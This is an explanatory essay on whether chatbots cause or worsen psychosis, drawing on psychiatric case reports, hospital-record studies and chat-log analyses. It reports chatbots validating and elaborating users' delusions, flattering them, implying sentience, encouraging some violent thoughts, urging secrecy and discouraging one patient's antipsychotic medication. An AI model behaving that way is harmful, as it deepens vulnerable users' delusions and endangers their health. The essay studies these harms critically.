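Psychiatrists already use "induced" in a fairly strict sense, for psychosis brought on by a drug. The MSD Manuals, a medical reference work, summarize the criteria in the American diagnostic manual. Doctors must know that the substance can cause the disorder. The symptoms must appear within a month of intoxication or withdrawal, must not have been present before the person took the substance, and must not last for a substantial time. They must also cause distress or impair functioning, and must not occur only during delirium, a state of acute confusion.

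Chatbots don't yet meet the first condition. For cannabis, researchers have done the experiment. *Cannabis and Psychosis Through the Lens of DSM-5* (Pearson and Berry, 2019) describes a placebo-controlled trial from 2004 in which healthy volunteers received injections of THC, the main active ingredient. Their psychotic symptoms rose modestly, peaked after 10 minutes and returned to normal by 200 minutes. The 5-milligram dose produced more symptoms than the 2.5-milligram dose.

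The evidence on chatbots is much less direct. Augustin and colleagues cite preliminary findings that sycophancy makes people more certain of their beliefs, and simulated conversations that suggest it plays a causal role in delusions. But people can become more certain of a belief without being delusional, and the simulated conversations involved no real users who could become ill.

The time limits are also hard to apply. A doctor can count the days since a patient's last dose of a drug, but people use chatbots for weeks on end, with no moment of intoxication to count from, and some continue throughout the illness.

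In one respect, though, the comparison makes "induced" easier to defend. A diagnosis of cannabis-induced psychosis excludes people whose symptoms are better explained by an independent illness, such as existing schizophrenia, but not people who were merely vulnerable. Pearson and Berry cite a study in which cannabis had stronger psychotic effects on people who already scored high on a questionnaire about psychosis-like traits. The review left open whether chatbots can produce psychosis without prior vulnerability, but psychiatrists don't apply that standard to cannabis. A chatbot could therefore induce psychosis in the clinical sense even if everyone affected had been vulnerable.

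Even with drugs, "induced" is difficult to establish. Keshavan, in *Substance- or Medication-Induced Psychotic Disorder*, warns that some young people in the early stages of schizophrenia take drugs that can induce psychosis, so doctors should look for earlier symptoms before they blame the drug. Pearson and Berry also discuss a reverse causation theory, that people use cannabis to relieve the first symptoms of an illness, although they say it is losing favour as the main explanation. Some of their evidence is stronger than anything available for chatbots. In one follow-up study, every patient who went back to cannabis had psychotic symptoms again. But they stress that it is hard to confirm that someone had no symptoms beforehand and fully recovered afterwards.

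Rognli (2025), in *The transition from cannabis induced psychosis to primary psychosis*, used Norwegian patient records from 2010 to 2015 to study how often people with cannabis-induced psychosis were later diagnosed with a schizophrenia spectrum disorder. The six-year cumulative hazard, a measure of accumulated risk, was 36%. Rognli thinks that this result, along with other evidence, puts the diagnosis of cannabis-induced psychosis in question. Some of the patients may have been developing schizophrenia all along, or cannabis may have set off a lasting illness in them. If doctors still can't tell which after decades of research on a drug that a urine test can detect, they have little basis for calling a case "AI-induced" based on a news story.

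"Induced" has a second use in psychiatry. The international classification ICD-10 uses "induced delusional disorder" for shared psychotic disorder, or folie à deux, in which one person transmits a delusion to another, who often sees them as the authority. Some researchers describe the chatbot cases as a technological folie à deux, but Augustin and colleagues accept the comparison only as a metaphor. A chatbot has no delusion of its own to transmit, so they think the belief takes shape during the conversation.

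### Four roles for a chatbot

In a 2026 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous argue that "AI psychosis" lumps together several distinct phenomena, which call for different responses from clinicians and technology companies. Torous is a Harvard psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis, Flathers is a computer scientist, and Roux contributed the perspective of a person who has lived with schizophrenia. Their abstract, which Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center has posted online, sorts the cases by the chatbot's role:

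- **Catalyst:** it brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person.
- **Amplifier:** it worsens psychiatric symptoms that the person already has.
- **Co-author:** it helps to develop a harmful story.
- **Object:** it is what the delusion is about.

As an example of the co-author role, Torous told the Harvard Gazette about a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. Court records showed that a chatbot had supported his claim to be an assassin and encouraged him to act on his plan.

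Only "catalyst" and "amplifier" refer to an effect on the illness. "Co-author" refers to what the chatbot wrote, and "object" to what the person believes, so a chatbot can have several roles at once. For instance, a woman with schizophrenia might come to worship a chatbot, and its replies could add to her beliefs and worsen her illness.

Torous also described three imaginary patients, the first of whom is developing schizophrenia. As this person grows more suspicious, they begin to say that the chatbot has supernatural powers, which makes it the object of the delusion. Torous expects that the schizophrenia would probably continue to develop without the chatbot. "Induced" is therefore the wrong word, and "exacerbated" would need some sign that the conversations had made the illness worse. "Associated" fits, but only because it implies so little about the chatbot's role in the illness.

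The second patient has a diagnosed mental illness and is managing it well. Then "an ongoing fake romance" with a chatbot keeps them up all night, and they withdraw from other people. Torous calls this the amplifier role, and "exacerbated" is the natural word. But the patient might have stayed well without the chatbot. If so, the chatbot worsened a long-term illness and also set off a new episode, which a doctor could reasonably call "induced". The review's term may not apply here, because Torous doesn't say that this patient has a delusion. The harm might come entirely from lost sleep and isolation, which a video game could also cause.

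The third person was unlikely to develop a psychotic illness but showed signs of one after starting to use a chatbot. Here the chatbot is a catalyst, and this is the only one of the three examples in which "induced" is clearly right. Torous believes that such cases are very rare and "very hard to prove". His example is imaginary, so he can specify that the person was unlikely to fall ill, but a doctor has to estimate a real patient's risk from the family history and whatever the relatives remember.

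The definition of a catalyst also differs between the abstract and the interview. In the abstract, the person must have been healthy. In the interview, Torous requires only that they have no history of psychotic illness, though his example is someone who was unlikely to develop one. Pierre and colleagues' patient had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but no earlier psychosis, so she is a possible catalyst case under the interview's definition but not the abstract's. She doesn't fit Torous's account of the amplifier role either, because it requires a documented history of psychosis or delusions. Many patients may be similarly hard to classify, since a mood disorder or a few odd ideas could make someone vulnerable without amounting to psychosis.

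Augustin and colleagues expect the two causal roles to involve different processes. In the amplifier role, the chatbot acts on an existing vulnerability to psychosis. They compare the catalyst role to joining a cult or coming to believe a conspiracy theory, where social pressure and a lack of disagreement can lead a healthy person to a strange conviction. If they are right, "psychosis" may be least accurate for the cases that best fit the word "induced".

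Torous complains that "any time AI is involved at all, it gets labeled AI psychosis", which makes it harder to notice the people in whom AI actually induced an illness. He wants clinicians to ask whether the AI was the catalyst. The term "associated" doesn't make that distinction, because it can describe a chatbot in any of the four roles.

### How neutral is "associated"?

"Associated" is broad enough to include delusions that are merely about AI. The Vanderbilt researchers kept these separate. Psychiatric News reports that, besides the 28 patients with chatbot-linked psychosis, they found another 28 who had delusions about AI but no record of chatbot use. In ordinary English, both groups have AI-associated delusions, but only the first can provide evidence about the effects of using a chatbot. A reader would have to look up the definition to learn that Morrin and colleagues use the term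 only for the first.

Another objection is that "associated" can understate harm. ChatGPT discouraged Shah and Morrin's patient from taking his prescribed antipsychotic, and he cited its advice when he refused. Shah and Morrin call any contribution to his illness speculative, and consider the recreational drugs he had taken a likelier cause. It is therefore reasonable to say that the chatbot helped cause his refusal, but not that it caused his psychosis. Using "associated" for both would hide that difference. The title of their report uses "corroborated" instead, which is more informative because readers can check it against the transcript.

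Pierre and colleagues suggest that if chatbots only encourage or worsen existing delusions, their role might be "more coincidental than causal". This uses "causal" narrowly, since worsening a delusion is also an effect. But after reading their patient's logs from before her first admission, they concluded that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions. This claim is much stronger than "AI-associated psychosis", the term in their title.

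The opposite objection is that the people who use "associated" define it in a way that implies causation. The review's full title, as Augustin and colleagues cite it, includes the phrase "mechanisms of delusion co-creation". Augustin and colleagues' definition, which Morrin co-wrote, requires the false beliefs to be "actively co-constructed and elaborated" with the AI. If a chatbot helped to construct a belief, it was one of the belief's causes. But Augustin and colleagues also concede that no reported case has established causation, which, taken literally, implies that no reported case is known to meet their definition.

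"Co-constructed" and the statement about causation can both stand if the first refers to what a person believes and the second to whether the person became deluded in the first place. In a case that Augustin and colleagues take from press reports, a user asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. It reportedly found references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. He must already have suspected that the receipt contained something, or he wouldn't have asked, but the chatbot supplied the details. If he came to believe them, it helped to construct the content of his delusion, even if he would have been just as ill without it.

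Augustin and colleagues don't draw this distinction explicitly, but they describe the shift from delusions about technology to delusions co-constructed with it as a "working hypothesis". That is a reason to leave co-construction out of the definition. If the definition required it, researchers would find it in every case they collected.

The August 2026 paper by Morrin and colleagues gives a more neutral definition in its abstract, which describes cases "whose onset or content appears closely associated with" long conversations with a chatbot. A doctor can apply this definition without deciding what the chatbot contributed. But the paper's introduction defines AI-associated delusions as beliefs "co-constructed within the human-AI dyad" (the user and the chatbot), which reintroduces the causal claim.

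## Can a chatbot cause psychosis in someone with no history of it?

It may be possible, but no published case proves it. The most persuasive case is that of Østergaard's patient, a Danish man in his twenties who became manic and delusional during weeks of intense ChatGPT use. He had no known personal or family history of mental illness and reported no drug use. In the other cases that doctors have described in detail, drugs, sleep loss or an earlier illness could explain much of what happened.

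"No history" can describe someone who has had years of depression but no psychosis, or someone with no diagnosis but a parent with bipolar disorder. Psychiatrists call an illness "de novo" when it arises for the first time, so a first episode of psychosis can be de novo even in someone who was very likely to have one.

### Drugs and lost sleep

The 26-year-old woman whom Pierre and colleagues treated worked in medicine and understood well how language models work, but she had not used a chatbot before. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, she began using ChatGPT for everyday questions. She also asked it whether her brother had left an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find".

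She spent another sleepless night giving the chatbot details about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her it could never replace him and said a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and told her "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital.

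Her doctors stopped her stimulant, methylphenidate, tapered her antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions cleared completely on the third, and she went home after seven days. She then resumed using ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and asked it for therapy. Three months later she relapsed. She again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. The same antipsychotic worked again, and she left hospital after three days.

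The chat logs suggest that the chatbot played a part in the first episode, but she raised the idea of an AI brother herself, when she was already short of sleep. Pierre and colleagues list her mood disorder, her stimulant, her lack of sleep and her lifelong tendency to "magical thinking" as other possible contributors. They think she had either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fuelled by lost sleep.

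Comparing her two episodes weakens the case that the chatbot caused her psychosis. Before both, she had lost sleep, taken a stimulant and used a chatbot heavily, but ChatGPT's encouragement was prominent only before the first. If she could become deluded again largely without that encouragement, it may not have been necessary the first time. But a second episode can be easier to set off than a first, and she already had the delusion to return to.

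Lost sleep is a rival explanation, but the chatbot could also have contributed by keeping her awake, regardless of what it wrote. She lost the first night's sleep to her job, but she spent the next night talking to ChatGPT.

The same problem arises in a case sometimes grouped with hers. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*, describe a 41-year-old freelance writer on AI and "quantum research" who was working longer and longer hours with AI tools and sleeping very little. He argued with his parents, went to a hotel and came to believe that "unseen forces" were targeting him because of his work. He called the police, who took him to an emergency department. He also thought a symbol he had generated with AI resembled one from his childhood.

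The man Caldwell and Ho describe had a history of psychosis brought on by anabolic steroids and cannabis. His father said he was using cannabis, testosterone and human growth hormone, and laboratory tests supported the cannabis and steroid use. Caldwell and Ho accept that his condition appeared to be related to drugs, but they think AI probably made it worse by reducing his sleep. He declined admission and went home the next day. They report no follow-up, so it is unknown whether he improved after stopping the drugs, after stopping the AI work, or without stopping either.

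The man treated by Shah and Morrin had no psychiatric history and no known family history, so he seems a better candidate at first. But his symptoms began after he took several recreational drugs, and he then slept about five hours in total over six nights. He was also stressed by work, gambling debts and the death of a parent. He recovered after several weeks of treatment, and was not taking an antipsychotic during the last part of his recovery. He called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". If he hadn't mentioned the drugs, his history would have looked almost as free of risk factors as the Danish patient's.

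### The Danish case

The Danish patient had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks and his master's thesis before he started asking it for advice about himself. About three months before his admission, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer impressed him so much that he began writing to the chatbot far more often.

Over the next four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement dating back to the beginning of the universe. He thought it could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT encouraged him, connected his thoughts to world events and urged him not to share them with people who wouldn't understand.

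His family first noticed a change about eight weeks before his admission, on a trip where he was elated, talkative and sleeping less than usual. Later he spent two days wandering the grounds of the national parliament, until the security service asked him to leave. His family took him to hospital on a day when he had contacted several prominent politicians to offer his help.

On the ward he became agitated, and staff injected him with a sedative against his will. His symptoms began to ease, and he left on the fifth day, although the doctors urged him to stay. They prescribed an antipsychotic, which he later said he had never taken. Three weeks after discharge, outpatient staff found no delusions. At three months he was back to his usual self but felt fragile and doubted himself, and at seven months he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

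The order of events in the Danish man's case supports a causal role for the chatbot. He began using ChatGPT intensively about a month before his family saw anything wrong, whereas the 19-year-old described by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas started spending most evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed his psychosis. Early mania might have led the Danish man to upload his diary, but then his friends, girlfriend or close family would probably have noticed sooner.

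Lost sleep also explains less in the Danish patient's case than in the others. In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard proposed that a chatbot might bring on mania by boosting a person's mood and self-esteem, keeping pace with their racing thoughts, fuelling hypersexuality, or reducing their sleep. The patient reported no increase in libido, and his smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, although his family remembered him sleeping less on the trip. Flattery and the pace of the conversation are therefore likelier routes.

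There are still other explanations. That spring he was finishing his thesis, a close relative was dying, and both his parents had just been diagnosed with serious illnesses. A foot injury had also stopped him from exercising. Many people go through similar stress, or use ChatGPT for hours a day, without becoming psychotic.

His doctors found no physical illness. The published list of tests doesn't include a drug screen, so the statement that he took no drugs seems to depend on what he and his family told them. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but in the case Caldwell and Ho describe, the doctors could check the father's account against laboratory results.

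The man's diagnosis may also depend on which manual is used. Danish doctors use ICD-10, which has a separate category for a single manic episode. The American manual counts one manic episode as bipolar I disorder, unless a drug or a physical illness explains it. An American psychiatrist might therefore say that this man has bipolar disorder and that his first episode happened to come while he was using a chatbot. Bipolar disorder often begins at about his age.

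Seven months is too short to settle this. The 13-year-old girl Aquilina described became manic after months of sending thousands of messages to a chatbot, and recovered within three weeks. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder. She had more warning signs than the Danish man, including earlier depressive symptoms and a family history of mood disorder, but her case still shows that doctors can learn a lot by waiting. If the Danish man became manic again without using a chatbot, an underlying illness would look much more likely, although ChatGPT might still have set off the first episode.

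Much of the evidence about his chatbot use also emerged late. He mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but the staff didn't ask him more about it. About six months after discharge, he read a newspaper article about people who had become deluded while using chatbots and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the full chat log only after that, which led to the final diagnosis of mania. The article could have influenced how he explains his illness, so his certainty that ChatGPT caused it is weaker evidence than the log, which dates from before he had heard of such cases.

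The case also fits poorly with Augustin and colleagues' comparison of new onset to joining a cult. The comparison could describe how the Danish man came to believe in a secret movement, but it doesn't account for his racing thoughts, his agitation on the ward or his shouting from a balcony at night, which are typical of mania.

### How clinicians read the evidence

Østergaard and the psychiatrist who treated the man conclude that chatbots may play a causal role in severe mental illness, even in people with little disposition to it. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that Pierre's team thinks people with no history of psychosis can sometimes become delusional in the context of immersive chatbot use. This claim is more cautious than Østergaard's because "in the context of" leaves open what the chatbot contributed. The woman's case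 clearly supports it.

Pierre has seen a handful of such patients. In PBS's *What to know about AI psychosis and the effect of AI chatbots*, he names two risk factors that he has noticed fairly consistently. One is immersion, or using a chatbot for hours on end, which he calls a "dose effect". The other is deification, or treating the chatbot as a superhuman intelligence or a god. In pharmacology, a dose effect is evidence of cause, because more of the drug produces more of the response. It is weaker evidence with chatbots, because developing psychosis could also lead someone to use a chatbot more.

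Karthik Sarma, one of Pierre's co-authors, is more doubtful. He told UCSF Magazine that a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no risk factors or underlying vulnerability, "but we don't know for sure". The two positions are compatible because their patient had several risk factors.

Torous, the Harvard psychiatrist who considers catalyst cases very rare, expected a wave of patients at his clinic when he began reading about "AI psychosis", but it never came. He told the Harvard Gazette that people aren't coming to hospital and saying that AI caused their illness. Even when a chatbot seems to be the trigger, he says, the person has often been staying up all night and avoiding other people, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis.

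Clinics are a reasonable place to look for such cases, but patients may not say anything that reveals them. The Danish man didn't blame AI when he arrived, and his doctors realized how important ChatGPT had been only because he read a newspaper months later. Psychiatrists will miss patients like him if they don't ask about chatbots, but they may count too many cases if they do, since a large share of young patients now use chatbots. This may partly explain why Torous saw no wave while Keith Sakata in San Francisco counted a dozen admissions in 2025.

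Hospital records give some support to Torous's estimate. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three of their 28 cases. That count is rough because they relied on doctors' notes and used categories that have not been clinically validated.

Girgis, the Columbia psychiatrist, said in the National Academy of Medicine interview that a chatbot strengthens an unusual idea the person already holds, perhaps weakly, rather than creating one. When the interviewer asked whether someone would need an existing disorder, a predisposition or a heightened level of conviction, he answered, "Generally, yes." He thinks the more common kind of case, which gets less press attention, involves someone with a known psychotic illness whom a chatbot persuades to stop taking medication.

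His account fits the woman who was looking for her brother, since she brought the idea to the conversation. It may also fit the Danish man, because ChatGPT built on thoughts he had supplied. But it would fit almost any case, because he says most people hold some odd ideas that a chatbot could build on.

The recoveries are harder to explain under his rule that full conviction is irreversible and usually needs lifelong medication. The Danish man recovered without taking an antipsychotic and was well seven months later. He may never have been fully convinced, but that is hard to reconcile with his patrolling parliament for two days. It seems more likely that the rule doesn't apply to a manic episode, because delusions in mania often fade as the mood settles.

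### The meaning of "vulnerable"

Pierre and colleagues list factors that press reports of new-onset psychosis may have missed. These include undiagnosed mental illness, a family history of psychosis, recent stress, lost sleep, and use of cannabis, prescription stimulants or caffeine. They also include belief in the paranormal, susceptibility to impressive-sounding nonsense, and a willingness to engage in fantasy. Any of these might matter in a particular case, but a person with none of them would be hard to find.

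Girgis's shorter list includes unstable moods, a low tolerance for anxiety, an unsettled sense of identity and "poor reality testing", which is difficulty telling what is real from what is imagined. The last is close to a description of psychosis itself, so in someone who later becomes psychotic, it may have been an early symptom.

A clean family history is also only limited evidence that someone was at low risk. In a population of 100,000, Girgis's general figure of 1% means about 1,000 people with schizophrenia. Roughly 2,000 people would have a parent with the illness, since each person has two parents, and at his 9% risk for that group, 180 of them would develop it. On these figures, about 820 of the 1,000 have no affected parent. The calculation is crude and ignores other relatives, and the Danish man had mania rather than schizophrenia. Still, it shows that doctors should expect many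 first episodes in people without an affected parent, whether or not they use chatbots.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that the early stage of many schizophrenia-spectrum disorders falls in adolescence and early adulthood, when people also use generative AI most. People at raised risk of psychosis are also more likely to develop problems with digital media in general. Coincidental cases should therefore be especially common among young people, many of whom have no known history of psychosis.

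This makes it easy to explain away any individual case. A psychiatrist who believes that chatbots can make only vulnerable people psychotic can say that the Danish man was under stress, carried an unknown genetic risk, or was at the age when bipolar disorder begins. Each explanation is plausible, and no examination of one patient could rule out all of them. If a hidden vulnerability can always explain a case, the belief is true by definition and cannot be tested.

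The claim that only vulnerable people are at risk is also of little practical use if the only proof of vulnerability is that the person later falls ill. A doctor can't use it to reassure a patient, and a family deciding whether to worry about a son who talks to ChatGPT all night needs to know whether anyone can identify the risk before he falls ill.

The opposite claim has a similar weakness. A case counts as de novo if nobody finds an earlier illness, so a doctor who asks fewer questions will find more de novo cases. A journalist who interviews one distraught relative will probably find even more. Even in a hospital, patients in a first psychotic episode may have had psychiatric care before. Bergson and colleagues identified 28 patients, of whom 17 were in their first psychotic episode and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. At least 14 of the 17 must therefore have had such a history,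 though the records may include drugs prescribed during the episode itself.

As with cannabis, a person's vulnerability doesn't rule out a causal role for the chatbot. It therefore helps to treat vulnerability as a matter of degree, as the stress-vulnerability model does. Researchers can then ask how much heavy chatbot use raises the risk of psychosis at each level of vulnerability, including the lowest, though they can't answer that from a single patient.

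### A fair test

Researchers would have to define low vulnerability before anyone fell ill, and keep to that definition afterwards. They could require no previous psychiatric diagnosis, no close relative with psychosis or bipolar disorder, a negative laboratory test for recent drug use, and a score in the healthy range on the scale specialists use to rate unusual beliefs. Some people who met all these conditions would still have a hidden risk, but this wouldn't ruin the study if that risk were about equally common among heavy and light users.

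The researchers would then follow both groups and count new cases of psychosis and mania. If low-risk heavy users fell ill more often than low-risk light users, that would count against the claim that chatbots harm only people with a recognizable vulnerability. If the difference appeared only among people who already had odd beliefs or a family history, that would be good evidence for Girgis's view. No difference in either group would suggest that most reported cases are coincidences or result from people using chatbots more as they become ill.

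Such a study would have to be very large. At the low end of the usual estimates, 15 people in 100,000 develop psychosis each year. If heavy use doubled that rate, researchers would need about 157,000 heavy users and as many light users, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If heavy use raised the rate tenfold, about 7,000 in each group would be enough. A study of a few hundred people could therefore miss even a tenfold increase.

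National health registers could supply diagnoses for that many people, but they don't record chatbot use. Participants would need to share their chat logs, because people who have been ill may misremember how much they used a chatbot and when they began. The logs should start well before the first symptoms, so that researchers can distinguish earlier use from any increase caused by the illness.

Researchers usually deal with a rival explanation such as poor sleep by comparing people who are alike in that respect, for example heavy and light chatbot users who all sleep badly. But if chatbots harm people partly by keeping them awake, this comparison would hide some of the harm. Researchers should therefore record how people slept both before and after their chatbot use increased. In the case of Pierre's patient, that would separate the sleep she lost on call from the night she spent using ChatGPT.

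Doctors who assess each new patient's earlier vulnerability shouldn't know how much the person used a chatbot. Otherwise their opinion on whether chatbots can cause psychosis might affect how hard they search for a troubled childhood in heavy users. The study should also follow patients for several years after a first episode to find out who relapses and whether they were using a chatbot at the time.

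Comparing siblings, especially identical twins, would also help. If one identical twin uses a chatbot heavily and the other hardly at all, their genes can't easily explain a difference in their mental health. Few such pairs will include someone who becomes psychotic, so this would work only if chatbots had a large effect or researchers could draw on a very large twin register.

An experiment could answer a narrower question more quickly. A company could randomly assign consenting, healthy users to a more or less agreeable version of its chatbot and measure how firmly they held unusual beliefs before and after. The experiment would have to stop well short of making anyone ill, so it could show that a chatbot strengthens unusual beliefs but not that it causes delusions.

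In their chat-log study, Sarma's group will work with Stanford researchers to look for markers that could predict a crisis, according to López González. The study can't show how often healthy people become psychotic after heavy use, because its participants already have a mental illness.

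## How strong is the evidence that chatbots amplify existing illness?

There is good evidence that chatbots often agree with users' delusions and add to them. It is less certain that this makes anyone's illness worse. Doctors have recorded cases in which it seemed to, and researchers have plausible explanations of how it could happen, but none of the main studies compared patients who used chatbots with similar patients who didn't.

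Amplification is in one respect easier to establish than a catalyst role, because it doesn't require showing that the person was healthy beforehand. But psychotic symptoms often rise and fall on their own, so a patient who gets worse during weeks of heavy ChatGPT use might have gotten worse without it.

### Patient records

In the Vanderbilt records, Bergson and colleagues judged the chatbot to be an amplifier for 18 of the 28 patients (64%), the object of the delusion for six (21%) and a catalyst for three. One patient's case fitted none of the roles. They classified no cases as co-authorship, perhaps because doctors' notes seldom record whether an idea first came from the patient or the chatbot.

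Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode. The amplifier group had 18 patients, so at least seven of them were in a first episode. They could already have been ill, because the researchers counted an episode as the first if the patient was seeing psychiatric staff about psychotic symptoms for the first time. By then, a person may have been suspicious or had strange ideas for months, and a chatbot could have strengthened those ideas. The existing illness in these patients was probably undiagnosed.

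First episodes were less common in the comparison groups, accounting for three of the 17 patients who had used a chatbot harmlessly, for example to find recipes, and eight of the 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that the early phase of psychosis makes people particularly vulnerable. How doctors take notes could also explain some of the difference. Doctors will ask newly psychotic patients what has changed in recent months, so chatbot use is likely to come up and enter the notes as part of the illness.

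The 64% figure doesn't mean that chatbots usually make psychosis worse, because Bergson and colleagues put patients in this group only if their notes described chatbot use that had worsened their psychosis. The group leaves out everyone whose chatbot use did no harm. The figure also depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the notes. The records are reasonable evidence that clinicians at one large centre saw more patients whose psychosis seemed to worsen with chatbot use than patients in whom a chatbot seemed to start it, but the records can't show whether those impressions were right.

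Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard had already searched Danish records in a similar way for *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*. As Petrova (2026) describes in *AI and mental health*, they searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. The notes covered nearly 54,000 patients whom the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region had treated between September 2022 and June 2025. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and agreed that 38 patients had possibly been harmed.

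The largest group, 11 of the 38 cases, mainly involved delusions. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders, in which patients used a chatbot to fixate on counting calories. A few patients had worse mania or used a chatbot compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts. The study therefore did not find 38 cases of AI psychosis. The researchers also counted a case as potentially harmful if the chatbot was merely the object of a delusion. Danish privacy rules kept them from describing individual patients, so readers can't check how many of the 11 delusion cases look like amplification.

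Petrova reports that, in the same notes, 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

Entries about possible harm became more frequent over the period. In NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026), Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. He accepts that the study doesn't document a direct causal link, but thinks doctors now know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. But *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, states that the existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Both positions are reasonable, because a doctor can advise a patient to be careful about a plausible risk before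 anyone has proved it.

A survey complicates the idea that chatbots mainly amplify existing illness. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm, 95 from the people affected and 90 from people who knew them. The researchers judged that delusions were clearly present in 102. Only 32.4% of the 185 accounts mentioned an earlier mental illness, and 5.9% (about 11) mentioned an earlier psychosis. At Vanderbilt, by contrast, 25 of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication.

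The survey and the hospital records probably differ because they cover different people. Hospitals see people who are ill enough to need treatment, and have their medical histories. A survey about harm from chatbots attracts people who blame a chatbot, and someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years has less reason to blame one. Respondents may also leave out an earlier illness or, if they are writing about somebody else, not know about it. The survey is a good reason not to assume that everyone affected was already ill, but it can't show that people with no reported history of illness were healthy.

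The study also offers limited support for the usual explanation, that chatbots make delusions worse by agreeing with them. The researchers found that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102 accounts that involved delusions. The true number may be higher, since people summing up a year of conversations won't mention everything.

### What chatbots wrote to deluded users

Transcripts provide better evidence of what chatbots do. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, many of them from a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The model was GPT-4o in 81% of the chats and GPT-5 in 11.8%.

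The researchers wrote 28 labels, such as "endorses a delusion", and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply them to every message because there were too many to label by hand. They then labelled a sample of 560 messages themselves. Gemini's labels matched the majority human judgement 77.9% of the time.

By this count, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot implied or stated that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages and ascribed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. It told one user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

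Moore and colleagues write in their introduction that more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, but alongside their results they put it at more than 70%. Both figures include messages that simply summarized what the user had said, which made up 36.3% of all chatbot messages. Therapists also summarize what people say, to show that they are listening. The 37.5% figure is a better guide to how often the chatbots flattered people.

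Similarly, the paper finds signs of delusions in more than 45% of all messages, but this figure covers messages from both users and chatbots and includes any talk of awakening or machine consciousness. It also includes messages in which the chatbot overstated its own abilities, and Gemini and the human readers agreed on that label only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

The transcripts show users and chatbots influencing each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Moore and colleagues point out that such messages could encourage heavy use or result from it, and a person who has fallen in love with a chatbot is likely to talk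 to it longer anyway.

Some replies were dangerous as well as flattering. The researchers confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about other people. The chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases, according to the introduction and one of the paper's figures, but another passage puts the rate of encouraging or facilitating violence at 17%.

There is direct evidence that chatbots endorsed and extended these 19 people's delusional ideas, often over thousands of messages. It is harder to tell whether an existing illness got worse, because the researchers had no diagnoses and no measure of symptoms. They also left out logs that showed no delusions, so they had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, and chatbots may have flattered those users just as much. The study also doesn't show whether users or chatbots tend to push the delusions forward, which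 Moore and colleagues are examining in separate work.

A much larger study avoids the problem of relying on volunteers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million of people's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team used another copy of Claude to rate how far each conversation could distort the user's view of reality, on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

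The rating for potential to distort reality was "severe" in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100. This category covers replies that confirm a delusion and replies that merely give the user made-up information. The researchers looked separately for signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or acting on a supposed conspiracy. They found these signs in 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 700. Augustin and colleagues cite the study as showing that "severe reality distortion" occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but that figure is for the potential to distort.

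In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them. When they asked questions such as "am I crazy?", Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, replying with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users' theories then became more elaborate. Across the moderate and severe cases, Claude seldom invented a false belief and far more often validated one the user already had, which is how amplification would appear in a transcript.

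Sharma and colleagues also found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more likely the conversation was to have the potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions. But the study uses "vulnerability" for any kind of crisis, including bereavement and isolation, and not specifically for a risk of psychosis. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so a company that trains its chatbot on such ratings could end up rewarding the most harmful replies.

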